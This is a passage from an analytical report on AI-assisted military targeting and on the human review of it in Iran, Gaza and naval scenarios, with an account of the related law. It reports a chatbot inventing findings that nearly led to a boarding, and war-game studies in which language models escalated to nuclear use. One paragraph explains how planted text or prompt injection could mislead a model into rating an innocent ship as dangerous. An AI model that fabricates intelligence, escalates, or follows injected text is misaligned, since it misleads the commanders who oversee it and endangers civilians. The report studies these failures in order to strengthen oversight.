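Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count that puts the later total at more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, though people often give the period as a month. The daily rate fits an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported by Al-Monitor (2026), that the campaign settled into 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

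According to Manson's reporting, summarised by GZERO Media (2026), Maven could handle around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. The first day's strikes used about a fifth of the larger capacity. Reviews could therefore shrink to 2.9 minutes per target if the military used all of it. The average pace in Iran was closer to the 42 minutes in the table, if Central Command had the equivalent of ten teams.

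Nobody outside the military can tell whether Maven sped up targeting by shortening human review. Stanley testified that Maven cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and the time needed to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours. The testimony contains no review times, numbers of reviewers or rejection rates. Both improvements could have come from replacing spreadsheets and slides, which would not reduce human judgment, or from shortening the checks. Feldstein points out that some of the friction Maven removed was inefficiency, but some was deliberate, such as a required signature before a target could move to the next stage.

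Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. This is one person's experience, and the targets still needed authorisation. But if the officers who authorise strikes assume the targeter has already checked the targets, their approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears.

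### Gospel and Lavender

The most specific claims about very short reviews come from Gaza. Gospel reportedly recommended buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender reportedly marked people as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

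| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The military used Gospel to produce targets quickly | The military's own public statements |
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people | Unnamed officers |
| Officers spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising a strike | Unnamed officers |
| About 10 per cent of those marked were errors | Unnamed officers, describing an internal check of a sample |
| Officers could accept up to 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior fighter | Unnamed officers, with partial support from later reporting |

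The Israeli military disputed the account in a statement to the Guardian that month, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. This conflicts with the officers' account of how people used the system, but part of the disagreement may be over the term "AI", since a database that ranks people by suspicion can produce a list of targets whether or not anyone calls it AI. The statement did not include review times, which would have been the most useful rebuttal.

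In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) review such systems in the United States, Ukraine and Israel, and caution that the software's exact role in a particular strike is difficult to identify without privileged access. The same caution applies to the 20 seconds, because six officers could describe their own practice accurately without knowing what other units did.

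If the claim is true, the time was far too short. At 20 seconds per name, one person could clear all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. The officers said they used the 20 seconds mainly to check that the target was male, which could catch a woman listed by mistake but not a male police officer or aid worker.

The 10 per cent error rate alone can't show how many civilians were harmed. Feldstein says it presumably meant thousands were killed or wounded by mistake. Ten per cent of the list is 3,700 people, but the military did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. The rate also leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on correctly identified fighters, and they could easily outnumber the people the system misidentified.

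Those deaths depended mostly on rules that commanders set. Responsible Statecraft, an American magazine critical of US military policy, stresses that Lavender had official approval and that officers had permission to kill up to 20 civilians for each junior operative. In December 2024, The New York Times reported on an order from the first hours of the war that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed and said its forces had followed the law. Longer reviews reduce mistakes about who the target is, but an officer who spent an hour on a target and applied that limit correctly could still approve a strike expected to kill 20 civilians.

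### What speed can buy

Some targets can move or fire before a slow review is finished. Manson describes a case where the United States told Ukraine about what it believed was a Russian mobile missile launcher, and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later. A 25-minute review would have given it time to drive away or fire. Klare reports that US officials see a similar advantage in Iran, where quick and repeated strikes kept Iranian forces from recovering. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that AI helps leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". In a statement carried by Newswav, he added that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

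Retired General Joseph Votel told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection because it gets through large amounts of data much faster than people. In the same article, retired Lieutenant General David Deptula distinguishes AI that supports the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, from AI that controls it. Global Security Review argues that AI in the US system only supports the kill chain because analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it, and Army doctrine gives commanders final approval.

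Doctrine is good evidence about who has the authority to approve, but poor evidence about how much attention they can give.

Speed could also improve reviews. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool that offers targeting officers additional data, which they confirm or reject before it goes into checks for civilian harm. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which works to reduce civilian deaths, thinks AI could help militaries improve their record on civilian harm. If software saves a reviewer ten minutes of searching, the reviewer can use that time to examine a block of flats near the target.

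The ten minutes saved allow better reviews if a headquarters holds the number of targets steady, but lead to more strikes if it raises that number. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day with the same teams would use up all the time saved.

### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, Feldstein and four others from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The list included nobody from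 the Pentagon, whose staff were best placed to say how long reviews took.

Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British policy institute, had made the same argument in the spring. In remarks that Klare quotes, she worried that approval could become "a mere formality" if people just rely on the machine's output. Maven adds to this concern because, according to Feldstein, it produces "automated legal justifications" along with the target. An officer who has three minutes to decide and is given a well-written argument for striking is unlikely to come up with the argument against it.

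The critics have a plausible mechanism and some worrying accounts, but no measurements of how reviewers perform at different speeds. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that existing tests of AI models reveal little about how people use AI under time pressure and in a military hierarchy, or about how their skills fade. An armed force could measure the effect of speed in an exercise by giving teams the same files, some with known errors, and allowing them 3, 15 or 40 minutes per target. If the teams with 3 minutes caught as many errors as the others, the critics would be wrong about the time limit.

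### What each remedy costs

The simplest protection is to cap the number of targets each team may approve. With a minimum of 25 minutes per target, the ten teams could approve at most 576 a day. The Iran campaign averaged 340 a day, so the cap would have affected only the busiest days. The teams would have had to review over 400 of the first day's targets before the war or leave them for a later day. The side that chooses when a war starts can usually review targets in advance, but a country under surprise attack can't, so a cap would restrict it more. Caps can also backfire if commanders treat them as quotas.

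Commanders can instead keep the pace and divide the review time unevenly. If 800 of 1,000 targets are low-risk and get eight minutes each, the teams have 40 minutes for each of the other 200. The military disadvantage is small if the sorting is right. The sorting can't rely on the target's label, which was wrong in Minab. Safer criteria would be distance from homes, the age of the newest evidence and whether the site has a separate public entrance.

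Audits can show whether the reviews work. Suppose a separate team rechecks a random 5 per cent of approved targets before launch, spending an hour on each without knowing what the first team concluded. At 1,000 approved targets a day, this would require just over two more teams working round the clock and delay one strike in twenty. If 2 per cent of approvals are wrong and the auditors recognise every error, they will find about one a day. That is enough to reveal a problem, but about 19 wrong approvals a day would remain among the targets they didn't check.

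A more drastic option is a pause, in which the software stops proposing new fixed targets until the teams catch up. It could start, for example, when the oldest file has waited four hours. A pause would do the most military harm if it covered moving targets, so a launcher preparing to fire would need an exemption, and staff would be tempted to stretch it. An opponent might also set out decoys to fill the queue and trigger a pause.

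A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The text, published as the Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), applies this requirement for five years and would also have the Pentagon identify each person responsible for authorising a use of force. At ten minutes per check, 5,000 targets a day would require 35 people on duty at all times. A large military could staff that, but the check is worth the delay only if the second source is really independent.

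Armed forces can also hire or reassign more reviewers without slowing operations. If Maven really lets 20 people do the work of 2,000, an army could assign 200 of the other 1,980 to review targets. Working in pairs on three shifts, they would have about 48 minutes for each of 1,000 targets a day. They would need training, and some would have to come from jobs that commanders value more, but the army would still keep nine tenths of the staff savings.

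Adding reviewers doesn't reduce the load on a commander who must give final approval to every target. At 1,000 targets a day, a single commander would have less than a minute and a half for each, even without sleeping. The usual solution is to let lower-ranking officers approve more targets, as Israel reportedly did in 2023. That spreads the work but also gives hard decisions to less experienced officers, so senior commanders should keep the cases with the greatest risk to civilians.

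### Signs that review has become nominal

Targeting software can record when reviewers open a file, what they look at and when they decide. A headquarters can use those logs to spot reviews that are mostly a formality, but any sign of this in the logs can also have a harmless cause.

| Sign | Possible harmless cause | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve nearly everything | Earlier screening removed the bad targets | Compare rejections with the errors that auditors find |
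| Decision times hardly vary | The targets are very similar | Compare an isolated radar with a building in a town |
| Reviews get shorter as the queue grows | A batch of easy targets arrived | Compare similar targets on quiet and busy days |
| Nobody asks for more evidence | The files are complete | Check the date of the newest image in a sample |
| Reviewers decide without opening the images | They know the target from earlier work | Ask them to describe what is next to it |

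A high approval rate is easy to notice but also easy to misread, because it can mean either that reviewers are missing bad targets or that few of the proposed targets are bad. Suppose auditors estimate that 5 per cent of proposed targets are bad, and that a careful team catches four fifths of those. Out of 1,000 proposals, the team should reject about 40. If it rejects only two, it is missing nearly all the bad ones. But if better screening has cut the share of bad proposals to 0.25 per cent, a careful team would reject about two.

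A reviewer who thinks about each case will spend longer on some than on others, so a long run of 20-second approvals suggests that time pressure is determining how long each review takes. Reviewers who know they are being timed may leave files open while they do something else, which makes the times look better without improving the reviews. A request for evidence that leads the team to drop a target is harder to fake, so a commander should ask for recent examples. If a team has approved thousands of targets and can't produce one, the commander should have another team recheck its latest approvals before anyone launches a strike.

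## Deciding whether AI may also judge significance

A targeting officer with three minutes to approve a strike relies heavily on the existing file, and software increasingly writes part of it. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can summarise intelligence, rank targets by importance and draft courses of action. The officer then receives an interpretation of the evidence as well as an alert.

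### From an alert to an interpretation

Suppose the watch centre adds a language model to its software. When the cargo ship slows near the cable, the analyst sees a short text beside the anomaly score, stating that the master has reported engine trouble, the ship has a clean safety record, and the alert is low priority. All of this may be accurate, but if the model left out two slow passes the ship made over the same cable last month, the analyst has no particular reason to look for them.

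A ranking is harder to check than a summary because it mixes facts with values. Suppose there is one patrol vessel and two suspicious ships. The first ship has a 2 per cent chance of damaging a power cable, and the second has a 6 per cent chance of damaging an old data cable. If the power cable is worth five times as much as the data cable, the first ship should take priority, since 2 × 5 is greater than 6 × 1. If the power cable is worth only twice as much, the second ship should take priority. A model that ranks the ships by importance has to use a ratio like this, even if nobody gave it one.

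A recommendation proposes an action, such as sending the vessel to the first ship. A decision is an order from someone who has the authority to give it and is accountable for the result. The two are very different formally and legally, but a commander with one vessel and no time to read about the second ship will probably send the vessel to whichever ship is at the top of the list. The ranking may therefore determine the decision even though the software recommended nothing.

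### What Claude did inside Maven

Accounts differ on how much Claude did inside Maven during the war with Iran. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Military Times reports that "the software" generated hundreds of strike coordinates, which helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Both cite The Washington Post, so Kane and Chaudhry may have confused the number of targets hit with the number the software proposed.

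Officials discussing the Minab strike said that Claude only helped identify points of interest. The disagreement may be partly about words, because a point of interest becomes a target only when somebody puts it on a list. If the reports of prioritising are right, though, Claude was ranking targets, which goes well beyond spotting anomalies. None of these accounts describes Claude approving a strike, and none includes the ranking criteria or how often officers changed the order, which would be the best evidence of how much judgment officers had left to the software.

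Maven began with the narrower job of recognising objects in drone footage. Katrina Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that a colonel's push for a single digital map of the battlefield was controversial within the team. The Pentagon's AI chief says in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, that by September 2026 Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. One platform is easier to use than ten, but staff lose a simple check, because when two separate systems give conflicting results about a building, at least one of them must be wrong.

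The Pentagon wants to go further. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, Tucker (2026) reports on software agents, which carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one, and on continuing concerns about how to govern them.

### Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument

The best-known argument that people will remain essential comes from economics. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that when machine learning makes prediction cheaper, demand rises for the good data and judgment that make predictions useful, just as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. Judgment is needed because a prediction can't guide action until somebody has decided what the possible outcomes are worth.

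They illustrate this with medicine. Some diagnoses lead to one clear treatment, so a developer could write the treatment into the software in advance and leave the doctor with little to do. But the right treatment for diabetes, depression or hypertension depends on the patient, so a better diagnosis does not remove the need for a doctor's judgment. If software makes diagnosis cheap enough that many more people receive one, doctors will have more of these judgments to make.

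If leaders can specify the judgment in advance, they can concentrate decisions at the top and have machines apply them. Otherwise, people throughout the organisation have to make more decisions. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the second case to be more common in war, when good data and clear judgment are more needed but harder to get. The data are often missing, unreliable or manipulated by an enemy, and allies or political leaders may disagree about the aims.

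Military history partly supports the argument. Precision weapons let armed forces replace massed fire with smaller forces and better information, but they then needed larger headquarters and more educated staff to work out what to hit. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to continue this trend. Junior personnel will need to see the software's predictions, assess whether the underlying data are reliable, understand the local politics well enough to know whether acting would help, and reconfigure systems when conditions change.

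This gives an opponent who can't beat the predictions a reason to target judgment instead, by changing the problem, spreading disinformation, or provoking moral controversy that divides an alliance. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore think AI could make wars longer and less decisive, although it is usually promoted as a way to speed them up.

The argument is persuasive about what armed forces will need, but less so about what they will do. Even if human judgment becomes more valuable, they may not fund more of it. The Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff while expanding its use of AI, although those staff were among the people who could have identified what the predictions missed.

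### What language models change

Goldfarb and Lindsay's 2020 essay treated recent AI as a prediction technology, not as progress towards automating the human mind. This distinction is harder to apply to language models, because engineers train them partly by having them predict text, and much of that text contains judgments. A model trained on naval doctrine, old orders and arguments about sabotage can write a sensible paragraph on why an island's only cable matters more than a spare one.

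The biggest change is how much judgment people can specify in advance. Older software needs exact conditions, such as a speed below nine knots within a mile of a cable. A commander can instruct a language model in ordinary words, such as "Protect the island's link first, and don't leave the port uncovered at night unless damage looks likely." The model can apply this to cases that nobody listed, such as a burning ferry that needs the same patrol vessel. Goldfarb and Lindsay's principle still holds, but tasks that they would reasonably have left to people in 2020 may now be suitable for automation.

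Applying the instruction is still partly prediction, because the model is estimating what the commander would want. It may do this very well, but it can't determine what the commander *should* want when the instruction contradicts itself, or when protecting the port has become pointless since the order was written. Someone also has to notice when the situation has changed enough to need a new instruction.

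Language models help less with missing data. A model can read every report about the slow ship in seconds, but if none of them shows whether the crew intends to cut the cable, it still has to guess. It will also state its guess in fluent prose, which can make thin evidence look stronger than it is.

### The case for delegating more

The strongest reason to give software more of this work is that people often do it badly. The staff in Kabul and the officers watching Gaza had experience and local knowledge but still misread the evidence. In the Air Force's third battle-management trial, the best software produced viable plans twice as often as people did, though the comparison favoured the machine. Armed forces should therefore compare a model with the officers who would otherwise do the job, working at night with a full queue, rather than with an ideal commander.

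A model can also consider more evidence at once. Before the Hamas attack, software could have weighed all the warning signs together if it had been given access to them, including those from secret sources.

A model is also easier to test than a human analyst. Engineers can give it the same file a thousand times, changing only the ship's flag, to see whether nationality alone moves the ship up the list. A human analyst given the same files would soon realize it was a test.

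Models also improve quickly, so evidence of their failures goes out of date. Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which frontier models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions and invented answers about nonexistent things up to 94 per cent of the time. The benchmark dates from April 2025 and its figures describe models that are several generations old, so they are a poor basis for predicting how often a current model with access to the right documents will make things up. But they show how much reliability can vary between tasks, so there is reason to test the exact task that a headquarters plans to delegate.

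Military competition also creates pressure to delegate. In the CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials say the United States must not fall behind in case it has to fight China or another adversary that uses AI to stay ahead. If a headquarters refuses to delegate and is too slow to stop an attack, people could die. That is a reason to delegate tasks where speed matters, but many judgments about significance can wait an hour.

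### The false report about a Chinese ship

The same CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), describes an AI-assisted interpretation that went badly wrong. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military claimed that a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying parts for nuclear weapons.

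An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's cargo manifest. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which quotes further details from CNN, the chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the cargo was for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went up the chain of command.

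The military began planning to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had produced it with the help of an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the material. They called off the operation.

People caught the error, but very late, and the public accounts don't explain what made them look. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with the discovery. That appears to be a misreading, because in CNN's text the analyst wrote the report and other officials examined it. The reason they examined it matters because if a required check before boarding exposed the mistake, the system worked, though with little time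 to spare, but if one official happened to be suspicious, a similar mistake might not be caught next time.

One source called the report "entirely false" and told CNN that it "almost started a war". The second remark is an opinion about what China would have done, since a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic crisis. The sources are anonymous, and Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon declined to comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story, notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying. Without knowing the cargo or the chatbot, outsiders can't tell whether the report was a complete invention or an understandable mistake about industrial parts with more than one use.

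The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. An analyst who sees a chatbot's answer on screen knows where it came from, but people who read the same claim in the standard format are likely to assume that it has passed the standard checks. The officials learned late that AI was involved, which suggests that the report did not make this clear. Readers may also have taken the combination of two kinds of source as confirmation, although one mistake about the cargo could have distorted how the chatbot interpreted both.

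This was mainly a failure of prediction in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, since the chatbot got a fact wrong. People made the value judgment that nuclear components would justify an interception. An expert could have checked the claim against the manifest, probably in less time than it takes to launch an aircraft.

Even a low error rate can produce regular errors when enough people use the tools. Hale (2026) reports in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that 1.5 million Pentagon workers use GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. If each asked for one finding a week, and one finding in 100,000 was a serious error that the user missed, there would be 15 such errors a week. CNN's sources do not say that the analyst used this platform. According to The Jerusalem Post, officials told CNN that parts of the government use different tools under different orders and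 safety standards. One office's precautions may therefore not protect another office that receives its reports.

### Why better predictions may not be enough

Suppose a later model never misreads a manifest. There would still be reasons to be careful about letting it decide what the cargo means.

Significance depends on aims. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that under UK targeting doctrine a legal adviser considers whether forces *could* lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they *should*. A lawful strike might anger a country whose support is needed for a peace settlement, split a coalition, or lead local people to stop providing intelligence. A model could estimate each of these effects, but it has no authority to decide how much coalition unity to give up to kill one enemy commander. Data can't settle a disagreement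 between ministers about that.

Summers wants allied governments to agree now on which judgments stay human, before the systems are fully in place. That is sensible, but Summers goes too far in writing that AI "reaches the verdict itself". In the accounts of Maven, people still approve the targets, so the concern should be how much they still decide.

Another reason is that people rarely find out in war who judged well. If the patrol vessel goes out and the cable survives, nobody knows whether the patrol prevented an attack or the ship was harmless. Even with perfect records, there are few serious cases to compare. If an officer judged 80 per cent of serious cases correctly and a model judged 70 per cent of a different set correctly, it would take about 290 cases each to detect the difference reliably. At 30 serious cases a year for each, that is nearly ten years, by which time engineers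 will have replaced the model many times. Replaying old cases is much faster, but somebody has to decide the correct answers, and where the dispute is about values, the test only measures agreement with that person.

Another problem is that analysts who use the same model can all make the same error. If a hundred analysts each have a 1 per cent chance of misreading an unusual cargo code, about one of them will get it wrong, and a colleague may notice. If all hundred use a model that always misreads the code, they will all get it wrong and appear to confirm one another.

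Opponents can exploit a language model that judges significance, because they can write some of the text it reads, including manifests, company websites and social media posts. A crew planning sabotage might file a convincing maintenance report a week in advance. An attacker can also hide instructions to the model in a document, which security researchers call prompt injection. A hostile state could use the same methods to make an innocent ship look dangerous and provoke a boarding. There is no public evidence that anybody did this in the Chinese case. People fall for planted evidence too, but an adversary with access to the same commercial model can rehearse the deception until it works.

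Finally, delegating this judgment to AI makes it easier to shift blame. An analyst can blame the model, its developer can blame the way the analyst used it, and the commander can point to a properly formatted report. Several agencies and Palantir already shared the work behind the Minab strike. Using a language model divides such work further and gives part of it to a system that investigators can't discipline or promote.

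### War games with language models

Researchers have studied how models judge crises by having them make decisions in simulated ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight countries, all controlled by the same model in each run. Over 14 turns, the model chose among actions ranging from diplomatic messages to nuclear attack. The paper tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Newer models have since replaced these five, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would behave.

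*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a newer study using stronger models, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, though full-scale nuclear attack was rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when there was a deadline. This last result is the most useful for a headquarters, because it suggests that a model tested without time pressure could give different advice in a crisis with a deadline.

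Developers have since replaced these three models too. The game's setup also matters, because a player who sees a ladder of nuclear options and a contest to win may use those options more readily than an adviser helping a real government. No humans played the same game, so there is no way to tell how much of the escalation came from the rules.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did make that comparison. The researchers had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, then had models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation simulate the same teams. The broad pattern of choices was similar, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on the model and the task setup. When a model simulated a team's discussion, the players agreed far too easily. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or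 as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

The harmony should concern any staff that wants a model to supply its dissent, because asking one model to play five advisers may produce five versions of the same view. But a model that differs from experts isn't necessarily wrong, since nobody knows which choices would have ended the crisis best. None of the three studies tested a commander who takes advice from a model, which is how armed forces mostly use models.

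### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on the use of Claude. Part of the dispute was about how far to trust a model's judgment. In a public statement in February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgment of trained troops. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and said it did not intend to take people out of such decisions.

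Amodei's objection was mostly about reliability. Tests could in principle resolve it, and the result may change as models improve. The Pentagon's position was about who gets to decide when a model is good enough. This position has some merit, because elected governments, not suppliers, normally decide how armed forces fight. But a supplier may know about weaknesses that its customer has not yet found.

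People debating autonomous weapons largely overlooked the uses in this section. If Claude puts a building at the top of a list and an officer approves the strike, the weapon is not fully autonomous, even if the officer takes only twenty seconds to decide.

According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon allowed one company's frontier models on its most secret networks until 1 May, when, after the dispute, it raised the number to eight. Having several suppliers gives it alternatives if one objects or a model fails. But each model makes different mistakes, so tests of Claude don't show whether another model is safe for the same job. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon has not added the evaluators, staff or lawyers to match. Its January strategy also requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. They argue that this deadline could defeat its own purpose, since operators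 will avoid a tool if nobody has worked out how it fails.

### Four questions for each delegated judgment

It is more practical for a commander to decide task by task whether AI may judge significance, because the question is too broad to answer once. For each task, the commander can ask whether someone can check the result, reverse it, explain it from the evidence, and be named as responsible for it.

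| Task for the model | Check | Reverse | Explain | Own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the night's reports | Compare a sample with the originals | Yes, by rereading them | Link each claim to a report | Senior analyst |
| Identify cargo from a manifest | Ask a cargo expert | Yes, until someone acts on it | Quote the entry in the manifest | Analyst who signs the report |
| Rank ships for investigation | Examine some from the bottom of the list | Partly, since a ship may leave | Show probability and value separately | Watch commander |
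| Recommend boarding a foreign ship | Partly, since intent is hidden | No, once the crew has boarded | Give the evidence and the best alternative explanation | Officer who orders it |
| Decide what a cable is worth | No agreed answer exists | Yes, by a new order | Refer to the aims of the mission | Commander or minister |

A check has to use evidence that the model did not write. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure, or asking another chatbot to review its summary without seeing the originals, does not count. The check also has to be finished before anyone acts, so one that takes two days is too slow if a ship arrives tomorrow.

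The harder a mistake is to undo, the stricter the other answers need to be. A wrong summary does little harm if an analyst soon corrects it. The same mistake may be impossible to undo in a report that leads someone to send a boarding party, so a model's output should be checked again before anyone uses it for something more serious. In the Chinese case, the identification was harmless while it was on the analyst's screen, and this rule would have required somebody to go back to the manifest before the aircraft took off.

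A language model's explanations need checking because it can write a plausible reason that had little to do with how it reached its answer. A person can test an explanation by trying to get from the cited evidence to the conclusion without the model's help. For a ranking, this means showing the estimated probability and the assumed value in separate columns, so that a commander who disagrees with the value can change it and see how the order changes.

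The owner must have the time and authority to reject the output. An analyst who has to sign 300 summaries a shift would not have time to check them, so naming that analyst as owner would only identify whom to blame. Somebody must also be responsible for the decision to delegate the task and for ending use of the model if it performs badly. The Pentagon is weak in this area. Kane and Chaudhry report that the presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance, which means ensuring that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but did not assign an office or any money to it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

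If a task fails one of the four questions, the commander can often still delegate part of it. For example, a model that should not recommend boarding a ship can list the evidence for and against it. If the model should not rank the ships, it can estimate the probability that each will cause harm and leave the value judgments to the commander.

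## Meeting the legal requirement for human control

An officer who orders a strike is answerable for it under the law of armed conflict, even if software put the target at the top of the list. The law of armed conflict has no general rule about AI. It does require people to make certain judgments before they attack, so a legal adviser has to check that somebody made them, and an inspector may have to check again years later. (In peacetime other law applies, and it leaves much less room for force against a ship like the one near the cable.)

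### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Just Security stresses that phrase in its legal analysis of the Minab strike, because a building that qualified ten years ago may not qualify today.

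Article 51 bans attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks. It also contains the duty of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Article 57 covers precautions. People who plan an attack must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians in advance if circumstances permit.

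The United States, Israel and Iran have never ratified the protocol. According to a large 2005 Red Cross study, all three duties are also part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The US government does not accept every detail of the protocol as custom, but it accepts the core duties. In 2023 it revised its Law of War Manual so that commanders must presume a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A legal adviser at US Central Command therefore has to check much the same things as one in a country that ratified the protocol. Attacks on ships at sea come under separate customary rules with similar principles.

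Courts judge a commander on what was knowable at the time. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who besieged Sarajevo, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered what a reasonably well-informed person in the same position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. This standard protects a commander whose careful decision turns out badly, but not one who failed to check the available information.

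AI makes "available" harder to define. The government had the American analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school, but the note was in a tool with no link to the target database. An officer at Central Command could argue that the note was not available to anyone planning the strike. The government has a weaker case, since it owned both systems and chose not to connect them.

### Where a detector helps

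| Duty | What software can supply | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | What the object looks like, who visits it, how old the evidence is | Whether it contributes to military action now, and what destroying it would gain |
| Proportionality | How many civilians are probably nearby, what each weapon would do | Whether that harm is excessive for the advantage |
| Precautions | Conflicts between sources, other possible weapons and times | Whether more checking is feasible |

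An anomaly score satisfies none of these duties by itself. A house with unusual traffic at night is an anomaly, but a commander still has to presume that it is civilian. Object recognition comes closer to satisfying them, but the law does not set a confidence level at which doubt ends. If software classifies 1,000 buildings with 95 per cent confidence in each, and its confidence figures are accurate, about 50 of them will be misclassified.

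To see where the calculation stops and the judgment starts, suppose a war has begun and the enemy is directing cable-cutting ships from a house beside a market. The software offers three options:

| Option | Chance of destroying the equipment | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb at noon | 95% | 9 |
| Large bomb at 3 a.m. | 95% | 4 |
| Small bomb at 3 a.m. | 80% | 1 |

The noon strike is hard to defend unless waiting would be a serious military disadvantage, because the night strike would achieve the same with fewer deaths. Of the two night options, the larger bomb raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points but adds three expected deaths, or 20 deaths for each extra success. The planners could also drop the small bomb and, if it fails, drop another. That would raise the chance of success to 96 per cent with 1.2 expected deaths, provided the enemy doesn't move the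 equipment in between. Software is good at finding options like this, which people in a hurry often miss.

An estimate of 1.2 deaths can't settle whether those deaths would be excessive. That depends on how much the house matters to the war, and there is no agreed way to weigh lives against military advantage. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh the two differently. It proposed asking what a reasonable military commander would decide. A standing limit, such as the 20 civilian deaths that Israel reportedly allowed, can restrain officers, but it can't replace this assessment because the military advantage differs from one attack to the next.

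The adviser should also ask for the range of possible outcomes behind each average. One expected death could mean that a strike will almost certainly kill one person, or that it has a one-in-twenty chance of killing 20. In the second case, another hour of watching might show which outcome is likely.

### Applying the rules to Minab

In his March 2026 analysis in Just Security, Joseph Orenstein, a retired US Army lawyer, separates three questions: whether the strike broke the law of armed conflict, whether it was a war crime, and whether any individual is criminally liable.

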